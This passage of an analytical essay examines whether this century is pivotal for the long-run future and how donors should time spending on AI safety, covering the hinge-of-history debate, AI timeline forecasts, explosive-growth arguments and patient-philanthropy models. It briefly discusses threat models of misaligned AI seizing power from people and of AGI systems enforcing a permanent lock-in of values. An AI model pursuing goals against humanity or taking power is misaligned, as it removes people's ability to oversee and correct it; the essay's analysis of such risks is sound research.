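Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill had changed Parfit's claim. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will in fact live. If we knew this, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that humanity might not survive its most dangerous period. Mogensen suggested assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction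 soon.

This small change has a large effect on the prior. Let N be the number of people, in millions, in the comparison. If we knew N, the chance of being in the top million would be 1/N. Since we don't, the prior is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over all possible futures. This can be far higher than 1/E(N), which uses the average population instead. If N is equally likely to be 10 or a million, E(1/N) is about 1 in 20, almost all of it from the smaller future, while 1/E(N) is about 1 in 500,000.

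Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. Other possibilities can only add to it. The prior is therefore at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, MacAskill's figure for a future in which humanity spreads to the stars, and at least about 1,300 times his more cautious figure of one in a hundred million.

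A prior of 1 in 77,000 still needs a Bayes factor of about 8,600 to reach one in ten, so the correction does not make the hinge claim likely, but it does allow evidence to establish it. Nearly all of the added probability comes from a future in which nobody follows us, where the most influential people only have to be more influential than their contemporaries. That is a modest claim for a donor who understands the risks and knows people who work on them.

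### Spending or investing?

Mogensen also doubts the argument from 1600. It relies on the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is itself a claim to be special and should have a low prior by MacAskill's own rule. The idea that later people have more influence is also odd, since earlier people can affect us and we can't affect them. Mogensen takes MacAskill's answer to be that past people who did good through their influence on us were investing, and influentialness counts only direct spending.

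That answer requires a clear line between direct spending and investment, and Mogensen can't find one. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. But he also suggests that people in 1600 may have had good direct opportunities to shape values through religious institutions. It is unclear how he would classify money spent on recruiting altruists. If we defined investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future, everything a longtermist funds would be investment, and there would be no choice to make between spending and investing.

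Actual grants raise the same problem. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that AI safety grants would at least train people who could respond later, and that kind of grant looks like both.

Even with a clear line, the trend that MacAskill describes may not help a donor decide. Suppose that a unit of money did one unit of good in 1600, whether spent directly or invested, and does ten units today either way. Direct spending has become ten times as valuable, but so has investing, so the donor has no more reason to invest than to spend. She needs to know how the gap between the two has changed, and Mogensen points out that MacAskill does not appear to compare them.

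### MacAskill's case for lock-in in 2025

MacAskill later argued for a version of the lock-in view himself. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. It is as if three equally important coin tosses determined how good the future will be, and one of them happened before 2100.

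An obvious objection is that empires have always fallen and religions have always split, so we have little reason to expect anything we do now to last for millions of years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. Values have kept changing because rulers die, can't choose what the next generation believes and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Rebels, foreign rivals and new inventions also upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove all of these obstacles to making values last.

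He borrows his main example from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In it, one power dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives the AGI authority over robot police and soldiers. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As newer systems take over the work, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not drifted. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a permanent treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

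Lock-in could also happen without such a machine. Stalin might have lived on as an uploaded mind or a close AI imitation, and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A government that designs its citizens can make them loyal from the start, so it does not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, people who can choose their children's values or make their own beliefs permanent might preserve the moral errors of their time.

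This argument assumes that someone can give an AGI a goal and make it keep that goal, a problem AI safety researchers are trying to solve. It is also still the kind of informal argument about the future that MacAskill thought in 2020 was too weak to overcome a tiny prior. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he writes that he is "not very confident that such events will occur".

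His emphasis has clearly changed, but the two positions are compatible. A century can settle a third of what is uncertain about the future and still be followed by people with more influence. The estimate is also about how much events will settle, which is different from influentialness, or how much a dollar can affect those events. The main change is in what he expects from technology. In 2020 he thought that growth could well slow down, and that rapid progress did not single out this century from the next few thousand years. In 2025 he assumes it is at least reasonably likely that AGI will arrive in our lifetimes and speed up technological progress so much that many of the critical inventions come within years or decades. If that is right, this century does stand out, but the case for the hinge then depends much more on AGI forecasts than Parfit's did.

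It also changes what a donor should fund. In Forethought's estimate, most of the fall in variance comes from things other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. An AI that seized power would probably build a civilisation too, so the long-run case for stopping it depends on that civilisation being worse than ours. A donor who accepts this reasoning would want to fund work on who controls AGI and what they can make permanent, as well as on preventing extinction.

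## 2020 to 2021: forecasts of transformative AI and the most important century series

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast came largely from conversations with friends. Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy assigned its own researchers to the question. Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, and Tom Davidson estimated what an outsider should expect knowing little more than how long the field had existed. In 2021, Karnofsky built his "most important century" series on their reports. He disclosed that he was by then co-chief executive of the funder that employed Cotra and Davidson.

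### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI systems learn through training, a long process of trial and error that uses a great deal of computation. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. Cotra asked in what year a project could get enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to her 2020 draft, gives one reason to focus on computation. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had the computing power to run them properly.

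Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model needs. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation went into "training" a brain. She considered six answers, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

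Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per moment as a brain, then estimate how much training data it needs. That depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be scored at once, whereas a model learning to run a research project might need months of work before it can be scored. Cotra used a short horizon of up to about 17 minutes, a medium one of up to 12 days and a long one of up to 32 years, all measured by how long a person would need to take in the same data. The genome anchor also assumes brain-like computation and a long horizon, but it assumes the model has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

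| Anchor | Median computation needed (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. For comparison, Google trained its 2022 large language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times less than even the lifetime anchor.

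The figures in the table assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. From 2025, the amount companies would pay for one training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

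A simplified calculation shows how the method produces a date around the middle of the century. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of the method, put the cost of one very demanding training run at roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021. The model would be ten times the size of a human brain, and each attempt at its task would take days, weeks or months of thinking. If a company could one day spend a trillion dollars on the run, the cost would have to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months. Twenty halvings would then take 25 years, making the run affordable in about 2046.

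Cotra did this for the whole range of anchors and got a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Because the trends are exponential, even large disagreements about biology change the forecast date fairly little. If Cotra's requirement is a thousand times too low, meeting the correct one would take ten more halvings, or about 12 more years at the rate in the example. But once hardware stops getting cheaper and spending reaches its ceiling, another factor of a thousand could take much longer or never be reached.

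In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that introduced her work, Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux", asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media, and said that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers will find methods it doesn't include. The blogger Scott Alexander found this modesty a little odd, remarking in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, although it ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding.

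### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to forecast AGI using almost no information about AI. He asked what someone should expect if she had been in isolation since 1956, when he takes the effort to build AGI to have begun. Each year she learns only how long people have been trying, how much research and computing power they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to the whole of human history, gives a first estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. Under this rule, the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure is m/(n + m + 1). By 2021 there had been 65 years of failure, so the rule gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%.

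That is too high, because the rule assumes that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. If we assume a chance of 1 in 300 instead, the formula becomes m/(n + m + 299) and the answer falls to 15/379, or 4%. But counting years treats 1960 the same as 2020, when far more people were working on AI with far better machines. If the field does as much research in the next 15 years as it did in the previous 65, and we count research instead of years, m is 65 and the chance rises to 65/429, or 15%.

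The 1 in 300 figure and the doubling of research are illustrative, but Davidson's estimates depend on choices like these. His best guess for the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%). The start date matters less than one might think, because even if people have in some sense been trying to build AGI for 10,000 years, a large part of all the research and computation will still fall in the next few decades.

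Karnofsky's own forecast was higher than Davidson's. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He wrote that Davidson's figures were lower "but not much lower", which is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for 2100. Still, closing the gap takes only modest evidence. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 requires a Bayes factor of about seven, and moving from 20% to two thirds for 2100 requires a factor of eight. By MacAskill's reckoning, two good randomised trials would supply that much evidence. He had demanded a factor of ten million for the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, but that is a different claim, so both requirements can be right.

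### From economic growth to a galaxy-wide civilisation

Karnofsky needed another argument to connect the arrival of AI with the fate of humanity. In *This Can't Go On* he started, like MacAskill, by arguing that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain 2% annual economic growth for another 10,000 years.

Some readers objected that people can become richer without using more material. Karnofsky replied on his blog, Cold Takes, that after about 10,000 years of growth at today's rate, there would need to be as many people as atoms in the galaxy, each having a year 20 billion times as valuable as a perfect one. He concluded that the economy will either stagnate, collapse in a catastrophe, or grow faster and reach its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years.

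Growth could also slow gradually. *This Can Go On Pt. 1*, a reply to the post, points out that growth could continue at 0.17% a year for 25,000 years, even if supporting one present-day world economy took as many atoms as there are in all the human bodies on Earth. That rate is faster than growth was for most of the history of civilisation. Karnofsky's calculation therefore shows that the present rate is temporary, but it allows a slow decline over centuries with no decisive moment. A forecast of explosive growth this century also needs a mechanism that would cause it.

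Karnofsky's mechanism is a feedback loop between resources and ideas. If eight people have eight units of food, and each has one idea that raises food production by half, output rises to 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205 units. If the extra food feeds more people, there are soon 205 people with 205 ideas, and growth accelerates. He thinks the economy worked roughly like this for most of history. In the last couple of centuries, families stopped having more children as they got richer, so in the example there would still be eight people, much better fed, with only eight new ideas.

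AI could restore the loop if people could spend the extra resources on more AI systems that come up with ideas. Karnofsky used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that would do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He also cited two Open Philanthropy reports on growth. David Roodman fitted a curve to the history of the world economy and found that it implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

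Karnofsky expected science moving that fast to produce technologies that now seem centuries away. His main example is digital people, conscious minds that run as software and could be copied, sped up or reset. They could settle the galaxy, and whoever controlled their virtual worlds might be able to keep a society's rulers or religion in place for billions of years. The result could be a utopia or a dystopia.

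If transformative AI arrives this century, he also saw at least a 50% chance that digital people, misaligned AI (AI pursuing its own goals that are incompatible with ours) or something similar would soon replace humans as the main force in world events. If that happens, he saw at least a 50% chance that the new main force could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Combined with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, these estimates give about 33% for the first transition and 17% for both. These figures roughly match the 15–30% chance he gave to this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

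This chain omits the possibility that several more revolutions as large as the industrial one will occur before civilisation reaches its final form. If AI brings one of them in 2060 and another follows in 2300, the later one may matter more, even if every forecast in the series is right.

### Is every view of the future wild?

Karnofsky had once found such claims too crazy to act on. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues in response that the alternatives are extraordinary too.

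If you think settling the galaxy will take 100,000 years instead of 100, you still believe that we are among the first of a vast number of people, and that out of hundreds of billions of stars, ours will produce the beings that fill the galaxy. The difference between the two estimates is less than one pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy's history. The alternative is to believe that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky gave that a probability of more than 50%, counting all the possible reasons together, from human extinction to hidden aliens. But he thought that being nearly sure of it would require a strange confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over many thousands of years.

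This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the subject because it is weird, but it is much less helpful to a donor, who has to distinguish 100 years from 100,000. Karnofsky admitted that the slower view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular".

He came closer to her problem in another post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, about the burden of proof. He accepted, much as MacAskill had argued, that a random century has a tiny chance of being the most important if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But if we expect people to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100,000 years, each of those 1,000 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it starts. His own estimate for this century was about 100 times higher, and he acknowledged that he had to justify the difference. He pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries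 than in all earlier history, and that people have been building AI for less than one century. Those facts favour this century over a typical one much more strongly than over the next, so most of the remaining justification has to come from the AI forecasts.

### Can a brain tell us when AI will arrive?

How much computation a task needs depends on the method. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with a minute fraction of the computation in a human brain, so the brain's total may be a poor guide to what an AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach along these lines in 2021. In the part of the dispute that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, he told an imaginary Open Philanthropy that people keep making estimates from biology and that "It's never worked." He also noted that forecasters tend to place AGI 30 years after the time they are writing, and Cotra, writing in 2020, had forecast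 2050. The imaginary Open Philanthropy replied that the same method would have given about 2050 in earlier years too.

That reply addresses the suspicion of a moving target, but not the calculator argument. The calculator argument isn't a reason to expect AGI to be far away, though. Yudkowsky thought that two years before the end of the world, somebody would still be publishing a biological estimate that put AGI 30 years away. If researchers find better methods than the brain's, Cotra's dates are too late.

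A different objection is that the forecasts are too early, because no amount of trial and error on present methods may produce real reasoning. Karnofsky doubted that "true understanding" is anything more than very good pattern recognition. He added that a missing breakthrough would undermine the forecast only if researchers failed to make it for decades, despite rising investment. A more practical version is harder to answer. Buying computing power doesn't provide the training data, and it may be very hard to give an AI millions of attempts at a task like running a laboratory.

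Some of the comparisons with animals could be checked. By Cotra's method, GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, was a little smaller than a mouse brain and less than 1% of the size of a human brain. Earlier models were closer in size to honeybee brains. Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, compared AI with bees and judged that AI could do the most impressive things he found bees doing, using about a thousandth of the computation. This suggests that AI might need less computation than Cotra assumed, although bees do a much wider range of things than the systems in Costa's comparison.

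Supporters disagreed about what kind of model this was. One commenter on Cotra's post compared it to a climate model and thought that everyone should forecast AI by adjusting its inputs. For example, someone who believes that data is the real obstacle could raise the initial requirement and slow down the trend. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), rejected the comparison because climate models are meant to include every major factor, whereas Cotra's model leaves out some that will almost certainly matter. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous training run, as the model assumes.

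He used it to identify the range of reasonable forecasts. By 2060, companies could afford training runs large enough to meet almost any guess about what was needed, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He could therefore sympathise with any probability from 25% to 75% by that date. His range was 10% to 50% for 2036 and one third to 90% for 2100.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the upper limit for 2036. He thought AI would probably have brought about a point of no return by then, after which people could no longer change the outcome, and that any one of several routes would be enough to get there. Karnofsky answered that people could have listed several routes to advanced AI in 1970 and 1990 too. He added that GPT-3 had been available for more than a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do anything much like a person's job. Kokotajlo conceded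 that he might have been just as excited in 2006, but said that the only route then had been an unprecedented breakthrough. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

The width of these ranges matters more to a donor than the median. A funder who saw a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and one who saw a 75% chance would both have reason to take AI seriously, but they would reach different conclusions about how much money to keep for the 2050s.

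### The dispute over explosive growth

In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that the weakest part of his series was the assumption that AI could automate everything science needs, rather than the forecasts. If AI could do only 99% of it, the missing 1% might hold back all the rest.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to get from idea to pharmacy, including six for clinical trials and official approval. An AI that did all the other work instantly would cut the total to six years, which is less than a twofold speed-up. Many economists expect AI to run into similar limits across the economy. They can also point out that growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year through electricity, antibiotics and computers. Karnofsky accepted that this was a reason to doubt very early dates for transformative AI, and that one might expect growth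 to be rising already if AI were about to transform the economy.

He replied that AI need not automate the whole economy. If it could keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, those industries might supply one another and grow explosively even if hospitals and courts changed little. He admitted that he had not shown how AI would avoid every bottleneck, and that he was relying partly on his sense of which people in the debate were well informed.

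In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad developed the case against the runaway self-improvement that MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that one slow step can hold back the whole process, that hardware and energy face physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements in what computers can do.

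The disagreement about ideas is over whether the number of AI researchers would grow faster than the amount of research each new advance requires. Suppose that each doubling of AI technology lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years unless something else stopped them. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down.

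There is evidence for both cases. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad less than it seems to, because chips went through about 20 doublings in that time, so each needed only about 16% more research than the one before, far below the twofold increase at which acceleration would stop. In most other fields Bloom's team studied, research became harder much faster relative to the progress it produced. An explosion therefore looks more plausible inside the computer industry than in medicine or farming, which is roughly the narrow version that Karnofsky fell back on. Even there, new chips need factories, which take years to build.

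Thorstad's argument also applies more strongly to that picture than to Karnofsky's, because a large population of AI scientists no smarter than human ones could speed up research a good deal without any of them becoming superintelligent.

AI might also matter less than its forecasters expect. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) raises the possibility that AI will reach some forecastable definition of AGI and keep improving at a pace people can adapt to, even though it would have looked like magic to earlier generations. Alexander takes fast progress more seriously, but in 2026 he was still unsure how quickly AGI would spread through society. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 50% chance that this would take less than ten years and a 25% chance that it would take less than three.

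How much this matters depends on why the donor funds AI safety. If she worries that AI could help someone seize power or build a weapon, her case doesn't require growth of 30% a year, because Kokotajlo's point of no return could come before the economy changes much. Her case does depend on explosive growth if she is funding the work because AI will bring a galaxy-wide civilisation within her grandchildren's lifetimes, and nobody had shown in 2021 that such growth was more likely than not.

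### What would be left without lock-in?

Karnofsky's other admitted weak point was the claim that a society could stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson had objected on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that rival societies would keep competing and so keep changing one another. Even if technology removed the other causes of change, it wouldn't obviously remove war.

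Karnofsky suggested that the first country to develop PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and end the competition, or that the great powers might divide the galaxy by treaty. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack. If competition did continue, the result might still be predictable, with the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings taking over most of the galaxy. Preventing that could be as important as preventing a permanent dictatorship.

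He thought that most of the hypothesis would hold even without lock-in, because this would still be our last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That would make the century important, but it gives longtermists a much weaker reason to donate. If billions of years of unpredictable change follow, good values built into the first AI systems may influence the distant future no more than the Sumerians' values influence us. Preventing extinction would keep its long-run value because extinction is permanent, but a grant to improve the values of those in charge would have to be justified mainly by its effects on the next few generations.

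### A call to vigilance

The lack of experts worried many readers more than any single premise. AI forecasting had no established field in 2021, and Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. AI researchers in one survey gave probabilities close to his, about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, but others in the same survey, who answered a slightly different question, gave much later dates. As in 2016, he doubted that the respondents had thought hard about the question. Open Philanthropy had paid for outside reviews of the main reports, with machine learning researchers reviewing Cotra's and specialists in probability reviewing Davidson's. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky found no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus.

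Karnofsky refused to wait for a consensus because a field might take decades to mature and transformative AI might arrive sooner. He also hoped that publicity would attract critics who could find a fatal flaw. This is a sound reason to publish the hypothesis and pay people to attack it, but a weaker reason to spend a billion dollars as though it were true, because the money could not be recovered if someone later found a flaw.

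Karnofsky ended the series with a "Call to Vigilance" rather than a call to action, and he did not ask for the billion. Because many actions could backfire, he asked convinced readers not to rush into doing something and then move on. He asked them instead to take whatever "robustly good actions" they could find and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act when the time came. Saving money to spend later is one way for a funder to do that.

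## 2018 to 2022: spend now or invest?

A donor who takes Karnofsky's advice to prepare could invest her money so that she can give more, or give better, later. This approach is called patient philanthropy. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has made a detailed case for it, and he takes seriously the idea of waiting longer than a human lifetime.

Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed Phil Trammell about patient philanthropy in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*. Trammell thinks the year you happen to live in is probably not the best time to spend your money, just as the person in need you happen to pass in the street is probably not the one who could make the best use of it. He also argues that waiting is cheap, because most people care much more about the near future than about what happens after they die.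 For example, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as the land itself, so someone who buys a field and sells a hundred-year lease on it has paid about 10% of the price for control of the field after the lease ends. If the same discount applies to the next hundred years, control from year 200 onwards costs 1%.

In the interview, published in March 2020 as COVID-19 was spreading, Trammell advised patient donors to keep waiting. He expected the pandemic to do most of its damage within a few years, and governments and impatient donors readily fund responses to that kind of crisis. He would save the money for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. An AI catastrophe would clearly have such effects, so his view is compatible with spending heavily on AI safety if the danger is close.

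### The best rate for a single funder

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard problem in economics, in which one person has a fund and decides how fast to spend it. Let r be the interest rate, δ the rate at which she discounts later benefits, and γ a measure of how steeply returns diminish. Her best plan is to spend a constant share α of whatever remains:

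α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

If γ is 1, each doubling of spending buys the same additional benefit, and the formula reduces to α = δ. A funder who discounts the future at 5% a year should then spend 5% of her fund each year, or 0.5% if she discounts it at 0.5%. A perfectly patient funder has no best plan, because she can always do better by waiting longer. If γ is above 1, returns diminish faster and she should start spending, because the enormous sums she could have later would buy relatively little. With γ at 2 and interest at 5%, she should spend 2.5% a year.

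The discount rate δ can include risk as well as impatience, so a forecast of AGI can lead a patient donor to spend as fast as an impatient one. If a donor cares equally about all generations but sees a 10% chance each year that AGI will arrive and make her money useless, δ is at least 10%, and with γ at 1 she should spend at least 10% of the fund each year.

### Saving while others spend

Trammell's main result is that when a cause has several funders, as most do, even small differences in patience can lead them to behave very differently. In the simplest settings, the less patient funder pays for everything early on, and the more patient one takes over later.

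An invented example shows why. Two funders have $100 million each, and any money they save doubles by a second period. Each doubling of total spending within a period does the same amount of good. One funder is patient and values both periods equally, so if she were alone, she would spend $50 million now and $100 million later. The other gives later benefits a quarter of the weight of present ones and, if alone, would spend $80 million now and $40 million later. Once they know about each other, he spends his whole $100 million now because she will fund the second period, and she saves everything and spends $200 million then. This is the same split she would have chosen if she had owned both fortunes.

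She would have an even stronger reason to save her fund if it were smaller than his. Trammell concludes that an unusually patient funder who controls only a small share of her cause's money would find a legal minimum on yearly spending about as bad as losing the whole fund. In 2021, two US senators proposed such a rule for donor-advised funds, accounts in which Americans had set aside almost $150 billion for future giving.

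In the forum thread *Phil Trammell*, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, ordinarily patient funder should start spending after about 50 years. He thought that a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait until she owns a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. He noted that she would probably never get there, even though the policy maximises expected welfare. A donor who distrusts tiny chances of enormous payoffs has as much reason to distrust this plan as Bostrom's numbers.

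For AI safety, the order of funders may be the reverse of the one in the example. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement by a group that makes small grants, predicts that the field will receive far more money in the coming years and cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. If everyone else will be spending ten times as much in five years, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given then will do a tenth as much good as a dollar given today. Ordinary investment returns over five years can't make up for that difference, so even a patient donor should give before the other funders do.

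### Interest over five years and over two centuries

Money invested at 5% a year, the rate in the Global Priorities Institute's example, grows enormously over two centuries. But much of what a donor wants to buy, such as researchers' time or political influence, gets more expensive as the world gets richer. For these purchases, growth in her share of the economy is a better measure. If her investments beat economic growth by one percentage point a year, her share rises about sevenfold in 200 years.

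| Years of waiting | Money at 5% a year | Share of the economy, at one point above growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 1.28 | × 1.05 |
| 20 | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| 50 | × 11 | × 1.6 |
| 200 | × 17,000 | × 7 |

The fund could also be lost to war, confiscation or trustees with different goals. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected multiple after 200 years falls from 17,000 to about 2,300. At 5% a year it falls to about 0.6, so the donor would have done better to spend the money at the start.

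If AGI is five years away, most of the gain from compounding disappears. Waiting until just before it arrives gives the donor 28% more money. To justify waiting, the last dollar she spends then must do at least 78% as much good as a dollar spent today. That is doubtful if the money pays for people, because a researcher hired now can work for five years and train others, while one hired in the final month can do very little.

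Early AGI has less effect on MacAskill's other reason to wait, which is that people learn. In the earlier example, the donor had a 60% chance of picking the right project and her successor had an 80% chance. That improvement does a third more good with the same money, which is more than five years of interest would add. A donor might learn that much in five years if AI systems change quickly and show which safety methods work. But she might learn it from experiments that other donors had to fund early.

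Some arguments against waiting don't depend on AGI. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion in cash to poor people, who put it in a global index fund and earn 7% a year. Since they could invest the money themselves, a donor who keeps it for the poor of 2126 has to explain why she knows better than they do when to spend it. This is a strong objection to saving on behalf of people who could take the cash today, but it is weaker for AI safety, where the main beneficiaries may not exist yet and can't be given the money.

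### A fund that waits

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth, put the idea into practice in October 2021 by launching the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, an early proposal, credited Trammell's research and MacAskill's 2019 post as its main inspirations.

The fund puts its money in a cheap global stock index fund and holds it until an exceptional need or opportunity appears, which might take years or centuries. Once it reaches $10 million, it plans to add other kinds of investment, because private deals start to make sense at about that size. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then holds at least $10 million. Trammell sits on the committee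 that decides its grants.

Founders Pledge now lists the balance of its Patient Philanthropy Fund as $3,249,320 on the fund's web page. New gifts and investment growth have roughly tripled the fund, and they would have to triple it again by 2031 to reach $10 million. The fund makes one grant a year, worth less than 1% of its money, to stay in practice at grantmaking. In 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, a research organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

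The fund's whole balance is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so it is roughly in the position of Trammell's small patient funder beside a large impatient one. It can do well if the important moment is decades away. If AGI comes in the early 2030s, the fund will have grown too little to matter much, and the committee will have to recognise soon enough that the moment has come. The grant to METR at least pays for the kind of information the committee would need.

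Patient donors can still give some of their money now. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism* quotes Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who thought that even the most patient longtermists might give 0.5% of their portfolio a year, compared with 4% for others.

### Two models with an AGI date in them

The simplest way to include AGI is to imagine that all AI safety donors share one fund and decide once a decade how much to spend. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and safety requires an uncertain amount of research. If the donors have funded enough research when AGI arrives, the world survives and they can spend what is left on other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. In a model of this kind, if the median AGI date is 2050, spending should peak at about 3% of capital a year in the decades around then. If the median is a century away, the fund should spend nothing for 50 years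 and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, it should spend no more than 5% a year.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached a much higher figure in October 2022. They also imagined a single funder, but one who only wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Each year she can save money, pay for safety research, or buy influence over the people developing AI. A stripped-down version, without influence or discounting, has three equations:

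dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

Money M earns interest at rate r and falls with spending x. Spending adds to the stock of research R, with diminishing returns if η is below 1. The fraction in the third line is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. It follows an S-shaped curve, so additional research helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The model weights each year's chance of success by p(t), the probability density of AGI arriving then, and adds up the results.

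In the full version, the best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s depended on the median AGI date and on how hard safety was:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% a year | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5–6.5% |

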